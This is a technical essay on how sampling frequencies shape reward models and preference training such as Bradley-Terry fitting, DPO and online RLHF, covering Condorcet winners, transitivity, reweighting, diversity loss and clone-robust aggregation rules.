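Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the fit in a way that accounts for this. They show that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimizing the average KL divergence between actual and predicted choices, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. If no set of rewards can reproduce all the choices, the fit is most accurate on common pairs and makes its largest errors on rare ones:

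| | Actual share | Predicted, model seldom evades | Predicted, model usually evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 65% | 60% | 22% |
| Prefer A to C | 55% | 77% | 60% |
| Prefer B to C | 90% | 68% | 85% |

With the evasive sampler, the reward model predicts that 78% of raters prefer B to A, but only 35% do. More data from the same sampler would not correct this error, since these are the predictions for unlimited data.

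A chair who sets only the order of the votes can't prevent A, the Condorcet winner, from winning. The sampler can keep A from ranking first even when all three responses are included, because the fitted ranking depends on how often each one appears, whereas an election lists each candidate once.

No change in the sampling frequencies can rank C first. A wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, so s(A) never falls below 0.5, which is always the average of s over the samples. A Condorcet winner like A can therefore lose first place when the frequencies change, but it can't come last.

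Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences when the Borda count decides. In the example, μ affects that incentive. With the evasive sampler, if the 55% whose favorite is A claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall from 0.805 to 0.365 and A would come first. They would have no reason to do this with the other sampler, because A wins anyway. Raters would need to know a lot about the model and one another to exploit this.

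### Why a wrong fit has to depend on the sampler

Theorem 2 in Munos et al. extends this result beyond the example. If the rewards that best fit the preferences under some sampling distribution μ mispredict even one pair of responses, then another distribution with the same support gives different fitted rewards.

The proof constructs that distribution. With the sampler that seldom evades, the fit predicts that 77% of raters prefer A to C, but only 55% do. Halve the probability of every response except C and give the freed probability to C, so that A and B each have 22.5% and C has 55%. Any win rate against the new mixture is half the win rate against the old one plus an extra term for C:

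win rate against new μ = ½·(win rate against old μ) + 0.5·(win rate against C)

By Proposition 2, A's predicted and actual win rates against the old mixture are equal. Its predicted and actual win rates against C differ, so the two rates also differ against the new mixture. With the old rewards, the predicted rate would be 0.67, but the actual rate is 0.56. Proposition 2 requires the best fit to match the actual win rate against the new mixture too, so the rewards have to change.

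The same argument applies to any mispredicted pair. It shows that some other sampler would change the gaps between rewards, but not that the change would be large or would reverse the order of any two responses.

### When the order can reverse

To see what reverses an order, write the difference between two scores as a single sum:

s(x) − s(z) = Σ μ(y)·(P(x ≻ y) − P(z ≻ y))

Each term compares how x and z do against the same opponent. If x does better than z against every opponent, x ranks ahead of z under any sampler. C never overtakes A because A has the higher win rate against all three responses: 50% to 45% against A itself, 65% to 10% against B, and 55% to 50% against C.

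If x does better against some opponents and z does better against others, either can score higher, depending on the sampling distribution μ. For example, A does better than B against A and B, but B does better against C. C can also overtake B for second place. C wins 45% of the time against A, while B wins only 35%, so C scores higher than B when A makes up more than 80% of the samples.

Such reversals can't happen when preferences satisfy a known condition called strong stochastic transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states the condition as follows. If at least half of raters prefer x to y and at least half prefer y to z, then the share who prefer x to z must be at least as large as either of those shares. When this holds and most raters prefer x to y, x also does at least as well as y against every third response, so no choice of μ can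 rank y above x. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy the condition, but so do many preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

The raters in the example violate strong stochastic transitivity. Since 65% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the condition requires at least 90% to prefer A to C, but only 55% do. Frequency can change the size of the gaps between rewards whenever the Bradley-Terry model fails, but it can reverse their order only if strong stochastic transitivity also fails.

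Disagreement among raters is one way the frequency of one response can change the ranking of others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of raters prefer option A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If all three are sampled equally often, B wins the Borda count. By the formula above, A would win if C made up less than a quarter of the samples.

The frequency of one response can also change the ranking of others when all raters have the same values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers raters with limited attention who would all rank A above B and B above C after careful thought. If C's fault is obvious next to B but harder to notice next to A, the majorities might be 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C, and 88% for B over C. Each majority matches the careful ranking, but a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks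 B first. A would rank first again if C's share of independent samples fell below about 26%. A response that makes another's strengths easier to notice can therefore raise the other's reward when it is sampled often.

A small change in how common one response is can reverse DPO's ranking of two others. Shirali and colleagues describe an example with three responses and two equally large groups of raters. When the first two responses are equally common, raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two DPO prefers. Such a small change is enough because raters are almost evenly split between those two, with 50.2% preferring one and 49.8% the other. If the split were less even, it would take a larger change to reverse the ranking.

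### What the result assumes

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, μ does not change the ideal fit, because one set of rewards reproduces every win rate at once, however often each pair comes up. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the true preferences on the pairs that the data cover. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the response with the highest reward is also the Condorcet winner. Without that assumption, RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

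Showing pairs solved the problem that Xu and colleagues found with larger candidate sets because their raters' pairwise choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with one reward for detailed answers and another for brief ones. Showing pairs protects against split votes, but when the pairwise choices do not fit the formula, the frequency of one response can still change the ranking of others.

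Sampling can still do harm when the fit is perfect. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate distributions, the comparisons always fit the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 1, the reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winners' distribution to its probability under the losers'. The *Olmo 3* recipe, in which a large model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones, comes close to this. If nobody filtered the pairs, the ideal reward would measure how much more likely the large model was than the small one to write a response, so the two samplers would determine the reward entirely. Independence from μ is therefore reassuring only if the preferences come from raters.

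With limited data, μ affects the estimated rewards even if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Rare responses appear in few comparisons, so their rewards are less certain. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how quickly the estimates improve depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses. Developers may also add a penalty on large rewards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their proof. When sampling is unequal, this penalty pulls the rewards of rare responses toward zero more strongly than those of common ones, so the ranking can differ from the ranking by s.

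The derivation also lets the reward model set each score separately. A real network calculates scores from shared features, so it can't always raise one response's score without raising others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires unrestricted reward functions. It finds that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the fitted ranking can contradict the majority's even if raters compare every pair equally often. A restricted reward model therefore adds its own errors to those that come from μ.

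Finally, the ranking by s requires that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. Otherwise different responses meet different mixtures of opponents, and no single function G applies to all of them. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with the same three types of rater as in the running example, leaving their shares open. They note that omitting a pair from the data can change the fitted ranking. With shares of 55%, 35% and 10%, the results for β = 1 are:

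| Pair that raters never compare | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, then B, then C |
| A and B | B, then A, then C |
| B and C | A, then C, then B |

When one pair is missing, the fit matches raters' preferences on the other two exactly, no matter how often each of those pairs appears. If raters never compare A with C, A ranks first however common C is. If they compare A and B only with C, as the NVIDIA recipe compared every response with one fixed response from Gemma, B ranks first even if the model would rarely write C. Choosing which pairs to compare can therefore remove the influence of frequency, but the choice itself then influences the ranking.

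### One label for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result that seems to contradict all this. The paper tries to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating basic requirements from social choice theory. According to the summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and selects the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

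The earlier condition helps reconcile the two results. With one label per pair, each observed win rate is either 0% or 100%. If the labels contain no cycle, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so changing how often each response is sampled cannot reverse the order.

But then the observed majority for each pair is one rater's opinion. If a different random rater from the running example labels each of the three pairs, the labels put A first 36% of the time, put B first 32% of the time, and form a cycle 28% of the time. So a ranking can match every label and still disagree with the population. In large datasets, the reward model also pools comparisons of similar responses across prompts. If many raters judge the same kind of contrast, the model learns from something closer to their average, and μ affects the ranking again.

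### Do real comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model?

A population's preferences probably don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a population can violate the formula even if every person in it follows the formula, because averaging the choices of people with different rewards doesn't give the choices of someone with the average reward. Across their two groups of raters, 49.8% prefer the first response to the second and 52.0% prefer the second to the third. The formula then predicts that 51.8% prefer the first to the third, but 57.5% do.

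Different instructions can divide raters as much as different values do. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one produced by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). A model trained only on helpfulness scored the jailbroken response higher 52% of the time, a model trained only on harmlessness did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time. The experiment didn't vary μ, but it used one score to represent two conflicting standards, which is when μ can matter.

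Shirali and colleagues also looked for sensitivity to μ in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and calculated how the answers would compare in pairs. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed which one scored highest. The researchers used a model of choice to infer the pairwise comparisons from real survey answers. They also selected this question from a larger set of surveys, so the result doesn't indicate how common such reversals are.

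Xing tested actual votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The test relies on a property of the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the log-odds around any cycle add up to zero. For the raters in the running example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.62, 2.20 and −0.20, which add up to 2.62. Any nonzero sum is a cyclic component that no set of scores can represent.

Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, measured by squared size and weighted by the number of votes. Chance alone would produce some of this, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best Bradley-Terry fit. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

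This is clear evidence against an exact fit, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose only about 0.003 bits per vote, part of which is noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence to p = 0.06. The votes also compare whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model for preference training compares individual responses. Pooling prompts and voters can create cycles, as Xing acknowledges, and could average away strong disagreements about particular prompts. The Arena result is therefore little evidence of how far μ shifts the rewards of responses to a divisive question.

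AI judges now supply many of the comparisons used in training, and their preferences can be intransitive too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether language models' inconsistent choices are random noise around a single ranking. After controlling for other explanations, it found significant intransitivity (p < 0.01) for every combination of model and dataset. Choices by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b violated strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine dataset, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare. Replacing a divided group of human raters with a single AI judge therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking that is independent of μ.

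## When the trained model supplies the next candidates

Training changes what a model writes, so if developers draw the next candidates from the trained model, raters will compare different responses. In the running example, frequent evasions (response C) led the reward model to rank the diplomatic answer B above the blunt answer A, although most raters prefer A. Training on those rewards makes evasions rarer, so later rounds may correct the ranking, depending on what developers update between rounds.

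### New candidates and new votes

In offline training, developers collect all their candidates before training starts. They can also collect new ones periodically from the newest model, as Meta did for *Llama 2*. In fully online training, every update uses responses newly written by the current model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places all three on one scale, based on how many training updates pass before the model that writes the candidates receives the latest weights. That number is one for online training, while offline training never refreshes the weights.

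Training is called "online" when the model being trained generates the candidate responses, whether or not people judge them. People cannot judge fresh responses after each of several thousand updates, so a reward model or an AI judge usually does. A reward model may have learned only from people's votes on much older responses.

### A loop that corrects its own mistake

Suppose for now that raters do vote afresh in every round. Let π be the current policy, and let the next one be

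π_next(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(η·s(y))

where s(y) is the average win rate of y against responses drawn from π, and η sets how strongly one round of training acts. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a family of updates that includes this one. It gives the policy with the highest average win rate against the current policy, after subtracting a KL penalty of strength 1/η for moving away from that policy. Bradley-Terry rewards would change the speed of the loop. They rank responses in the order of s, though, so within a round the same responses would gain on the same rivals.

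The table starts from the evasive model and uses η = 5. The last column gives the score difference that drives the next round.

| Rounds completed | A | B | C | s(A) − s(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.17 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.04 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | under 0.01 | +0.15 |
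| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | +0.15 |

B gains first because it does so well against evasions. After two rounds, C has fallen below 30%, the level below which A scores higher than B, and A begins to recover. A overtakes B in the sixth round.

A would win from any starting point that gives it some probability. Its win rate against every opponent is at least five percentage points higher than C's, so each round divides the ratio of C's probability to A's by at least exp(0.05·η), which is 1.28 here. C keeps getting rarer, and once it is rare enough, B's probability also falls relative to A's.

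If the raters held the same opinions but the dataset were fixed, the first round's scores would apply in every update. B's odds against A would grow by a factor of 3.5 each time, and after ten rounds B would have nearly all the probability.

A more general result from Chen and colleagues helps explain the recovery. They prove that no single sampling distribution gives the Condorcet winner the highest score under all possible preferences, but that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some distribution does. The distributions in their proof favor responses that raters like. A loop that moves probability toward preferred responses can reach such a distribution without anyone designing it.

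### What can stop the correction

If A starts with a probability of zero, no number of rounds can make it appear, and B takes over from C.

A small sample can have a similar effect. Ten pairs contain 20 responses, and if each has a 10% chance of being A, there is a 12% chance that A never appears. If A appears once, against C, it still loses 45% of the time. A neural network won't set A's probability to zero after one unlucky round, but it may lower it enough that A is missing from later samples too.

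Aggressive training makes this more likely. With η = 20, the first round raises B to 99% and cuts A from 10% to 0.7%. With unlimited votes, A would return to 11% in the next round. But if that round samples only 20 responses, there is an 88% chance that none of them is A, and then there are no votes to bring it back.

The result also depends on the reference policy. The loop above penalizes distance from the current policy, so the reference changes with the model. Suppose developers refresh the candidates and votes but keep the original evasive model as the reference. With η = 5, the loop then settles with C at just over half of the samples, B at 31% and A at 18%. The penalty keeps pulling the model back toward evasion, so C stays above the threshold and B stays ahead of A. A would come out ahead at the balance point only if η were above about 10, and just beyond that value the loop overshoots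 and oscillates instead of settling.

Fresh candidates also help little if a frozen reward model scores them. The reward model fitted to the evasive sampler's outputs would keep ranking B above A, however often the new policy produced them as a pair.

Finally, some preferences give the loop nothing to settle on. In the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. When X is common, Z therefore gains. Y then gains on Z, and X on Y. Chen and colleagues show when equal shares are unstable in such a cycle. Let ρ say how closely the reference follows the current model (0 for a fixed reference, 1 for one that always moves), let κ be the share of candidates that come from the current model, and let m be the majority's excess over one half. The loop oscillates if

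ρ² + (m·η·κ)²/3 > 1

With a fully moving reference, the left side exceeds 1 for any cycle as long as some candidates come from the current model. For the two-thirds majorities and η = 5, a small departure from equal shares grows by about 11% a round and goes once around the cycle in about 14 rounds. Lowering ρ to 0.8 makes the same departure shrink. So the fixed anchor that preserved B's undeserved lead can also damp a cycle, and developers cannot tell from the model's output alone which of the two is happening.

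Chen and colleagues ran the loop on preference tables built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, with four responses to each prompt. In the 118 tables with cyclic preferences, oscillations grew as the reference moved more freely or the updates became stronger. But the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can itself create cycles, so the count is weak evidence of how often real raters produce them.

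### Measuring rewards where the model operates

The main reason to sample from the current model is that a reward model should be accurate on the responses it has to score. With the evasive sampler, the reward model's fit is worst on A against B, the comparison that matters once training has made C rare.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe this as distribution shift. If no available reward model reproduces human preferences exactly, the one that fits them best on the initial policy's responses generally differs from the one that fits them best on the current policy's. In an earlier Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy against a preference model and found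 that the preference model's accuracy on the policy's new responses fell as the policy drifted away from the original data.

Even if the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly and sampling does not bias the ideal fit, an initial model may rarely write the responses that the ideal trained model would write, so its samples provide little information about them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch with a coverage number C (unrelated to the evasive response C), which is larger when the initial samples are less informative about the target model. In the worst case, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target. With online DPO, each round brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next samples more informative. In the number of comparisons needed,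 C then multiplies only a logarithm of 1/ε, although a separate term that doesn't involve C still grows as 1/ε².

This process can start only if the first batch is large enough. Kim and colleagues also assume that the votes follow the true preferences, because otherwise the policy converges to whatever the judge prefers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports Song and colleagues' related finding that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the whole space of responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

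### Reweighting old votes

New human votes are slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model with the old ones. They count a comparison more heavily if the current policy would be more likely to produce its two responses. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the data and π the current one, the weight of a comparison between y and y′ is

w = [π(y)·π(y′)] / [π₁(y)·π₁(y′)]

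Multiplying each term of the reward model's loss by this weight gives, on average, the loss that fresh samples from π would have given, so no one has to collect new responses or judgments.

After two rounds of the loop, the policy samples A, B and C with shares of 0.12, 0.71 and 0.17. Reweighting the first-round votes to match these shares gives comparisons of A with B a weight of 8.3, those of B with C 1.5, and those of A with C 0.26. With unlimited data, the reweighted fit ranks A first, as a fit to new votes would.

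The full method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy. After each stage, it moves the KL reference to the latest policy, because the corrected reward model should be most accurate there. Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a large reward model in place of human raters. The table gives the share of responses that this large model preferred to the dataset's reference response. The comparison method is ordinary reinforcement learning, using the GRPO algorithm for the largest model and PPO for the others.

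| Task and model | Ordinary method | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the votes and the final verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

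It is less clear that reweighting caused the improvement. In a single-run test on summaries, PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so most of the gain came with the new reference. Weakening the KL penalty in PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

The weights that Ackermann and colleagues used were also much closer to 1 than the formula's. Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few comparisons with such large weights would dominate the loss. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014, and limited them further by comparing the current policy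 with a mixture of the old and new policies. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for retraining in stages than for the exact correction.

Reweighting adds no new votes, even when the weights are exact. Among 1,000 independent pairs from the evasive sampler, about 20 compare A with B. Giving each a weight of 8.3 still leaves only 20 votes, and there is a 5% chance that most of them favor B. If no pair includes A, there is nothing to reweight. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting suits responses that the old sampler produced fairly often and the new policy produces more often. For a response that the old sampler almost never produced, developers need new samples and new votes.

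### Do fresh candidates produce better models?

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using the same original votes and loss function. A large preference model labeled the data and evaluated the final policies. On four datasets, online training produced better policies for the same KL distance from the starting model. Online training used no extra human information, so its advantage came from applying a learned preference model to new responses.

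To test whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of text, the researchers saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and used it for offline training. This closed little of the gap between the two methods on three datasets, but nearly closed it on the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena. Offline training benefited from data close to the policy at the start of training, but not much from data written by the strong final policy.

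Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. Even their offline candidates came from that model, sampled before this training began. A reward model picked the best and worst responses for the chat task, and a program checked the answers for the math task. GPT-4 judged the responses on the first two benchmarks below.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
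| None | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| DPO, new candidates every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 38.3% on AlpacaEval and online DPO scored 60.1%, a smaller gap but still a large one. In mathematics, refreshing the candidates every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. Periodic collection can apparently capture most of the benefit, at least when a reward model or a program judges the candidates.

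A weak model may not be a good source of its own candidates. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own samples with training on UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. One AI judge labeled both. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own samples and to 27.7% with UltraFeedback. Zephyr 7B's rose from 8.1% to 13.7% with its own samples and to 20.8% with UltraFeedback. After that first round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained more from its own samples, reaching 33.3% with them and 23.8% with UltraFeedback. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, got slightly worse when it trained on its own samples from the start.

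Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied candidates early in training and high-quality ones later. This fits the training loop, which can reinforce only what the current model already writes. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the other data matters too. Replacing 10% of the data with the model's own samples raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

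All these studies measure average quality, mostly with AI judges. None tests whether new sampling restores a response like A, which most people prefer but an earlier round ranked too low. There is strong evidence that fresh candidates improve models, but so far only theoretical evidence that they correct this kind of error.

### Does preference training narrow what a model writes?

The loop can remove variety even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a model writes two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first. With η = 5, each round multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.65. After one round it makes up 62% of the output, close to the share of raters who prefer it, but after ten rounds it makes up 99.3%. By then only 1.3% of independently sampled pairs contain both answers, down from 50%, so raters have far fewer chances to show that 40% of them prefer the second.

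The moving reference causes this. Kim and colleagues point out that with a fixed reward, K rounds are equivalent to one round with a KL penalty K times weaker, and the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. They advise developers to keep the original reference. That advice conflicts with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose models improved when the reference moved, but the goals differ. A moving reference helps raise the win rate but damages a policy meant to reflect how divided raters are.

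*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a developer selects outputs for training and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. If some responses are favorites of both, only those survive, and they keep the relative frequencies they had in the initial model. If the two sides share no favorites, only the developer's favorites survive, and the public chooses among those. Both sides select in every round, but the developer sets the agenda in this loop by selecting first.

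*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two 2024 studies that reported less diverse output after RLHF and DPO than from the base model, and a 2025 study showing that preference learning with a KL penalty can amplify dominant preferences. The comparisons with the base model do not show how much of the lost diversity came from preference training and how much from the fine-tuning before it.

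Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 to separate the effects of the post-training stages. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
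|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed little variety from Think, which had already lost most of it by imitating two teacher models. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources, so it had more variety left, and it lost much more to DPO. The small effect of preference training that Fortier and colleagues found in other models may therefore partly reflect how little variety was left to remove. The reinforcement learning here rewarded checkable answers, and the *Olmo 3* preference pairs largely matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, so the results from these stages don't show the effect of human votes.

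Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on programming problems from HumanEval, but 57 to 64% remained in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories can't be filtered for correctness. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, while an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values, Think lost 78%. We can tell from the embeddings that its responses became more alike, but not which views disappeared.

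## Aggregation rules that depend less on sampling frequency

When a model repeatedly generates the same few ideas, many responses in a preference dataset are paraphrases of one another. Standard reward fitting counts each paraphrase as a separate opponent for the other responses. Developers can change the fit so that paraphrases share the weight of a single response, or they can replace it with a rule that doesn't average over opponents.

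### Paraphrases count as extra opponents

In the running example, the blunt answer A gets a higher reward than the diplomatic answer B as long as the evasive answer C makes up less than 30% of the samples. Suppose developers draw both sides of every comparison from a pool of two copies of A, two of B and one of C. C is 20% of the pool, A's average win rate is 57%, and B's is 52%, so A gets the highest reward. Then they add two paraphrases of C, which raises C's share to 43%. The paraphrases add no new ideas and no rater has changed an opinion, but A's average win rate falls to 56%, B's rises to 63%, and B now gets the highest reward.

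Voting theorists call such near-identical options clones. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a good voting rule should not be affected by them. He defined a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one member of the group never changes whether the winner comes from the group or, if an outsider wins, which outsider it is. The definition of clones depends only on rankings, so two very different texts are clones if every rater ranks them next to each other. The Borda count is not independent of clones.

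A language model produces clones through ordinary sampling, whereas in an election somebody has to nominate the second, similar candidate. Most of the model's probability sits on a few kinds of answer, each with many wordings. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of wordings in a dataset often reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Clones and frequency are one problem, since the share of C-like texts in a large random pool is their total probability under μ.

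Tideman's definition is too strict for text, because some rater will always rank another response between two paraphrases. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) replaced it with a condition on rewards. They represent each response by a vector of features, such as an embedding of its text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any reward and the two responses get nearly equal rewards. The condition therefore limits changes to every reward, not only to which response wins. It applies only when the observed win rates match the population's, because with less data an extra response can add information.

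Standard fitting fails this test, as an example with three kinds of rater shows. Of the raters, 40% rank responses F, G and H in that order, 30% rank them H, F, G, and 30% rank them G, H, F. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response ten times as strong as the one ranked below it. Overall, F beats G 64% of the time, G beats H 64% of the time, and H beats F 55% of the time.

| | F | G | H |
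|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of win rates, one copy of H | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| Sum of win rates, two copies of H | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 |

The second copy of H adds 0.45 to F's total but 0.64 to G's, so G overtakes F. The copy is identical to the original, so requiring clones to be closer together would not prevent this.

These majorities form a cycle, but the reversal does not depend on that, because it also occurs in the pool of five texts, where A is a Condorcet winner.

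### Giving each region of the space one weight

Procaccia and colleagues repair the fit by making crowded responses count for less. They start with the space of all possible responses and assign every point in it to the nearest response in the dataset. The weight w(y) is the fraction of the space that ends up assigned to y, so the weights add up to one. Then they multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses:

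L(r) = − Σ w(x)·w(y)·P(x ≻ y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y))

The full version also has a small penalty on large rewards, which uses the same weights.

They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a unit square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the near-copy gets 0.395. Most of the third response's weight has moved to the near-copy, which is harmless because raters treat the two almost alike. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the third response had before.

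Without the penalty on large rewards, the derivation for the standard fit still holds with w in place of μ. The new method is therefore still a Borda count, but it ranks responses by Σ w(y)·P(x ≻ y), the average win rate against opponents weighted by their share of the space. Procaccia and colleagues describe it as an approximation to the fit developers would get from comparing every possible response, spread evenly over the space.

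They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each rater's reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. They also tested the weighted fit on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward under standard fitting changed from romance to art. Under the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They built the example to show the effect and say it is not evidence of how common harmful clones are.

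The proof relies on the measure of distance, and embeddings can get distances wrong. An embedding model may place "Take this with alcohol" and "Never take this with alcohol" close together because they share most of their words, but raters would react to them very differently. The weighted fit would then treat a correct answer and a dangerous one as near-copies. Two paraphrases in different registers can instead end up far apart, and each would get a large weight.

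Even a perfect measure of distance would not settle how much of the space each idea should get. If A, B and C fill equal regions, C gets a third of the weight. That is just above the 30% at which B overtakes A, so B ranks first however many copies of each response the pool contains. If C filled only a quarter of the space, A would rank first. The ranking no longer depends on the number of paraphrases, but it now depends on the embedding model and the boundaries of the space, as it previously depended on μ. In the Paris experiment, the space was a cube with one dimension for each number in the embedding. Most points in such a cube probably correspond to no text that anyone would write, so there is no special reason to weight responses by volume. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results for other choices of space and acknowledge that other weightings could also work.

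The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but a sampled text often appears in only one comparison. One proposed solution is to group texts into clusters and treat each cluster as a single response, though the choice of clusters then also affects the agenda.

### Counting majorities

Reward fitting depends on sampling frequency because it averages each response's results over its opponents. A rule can avoid this by keeping the result for each pair separate.

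Copeland's rule counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, regardless of how often each pair came up. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the pairwise votes least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions that approximate both rules smoothly enough for ordinary training.

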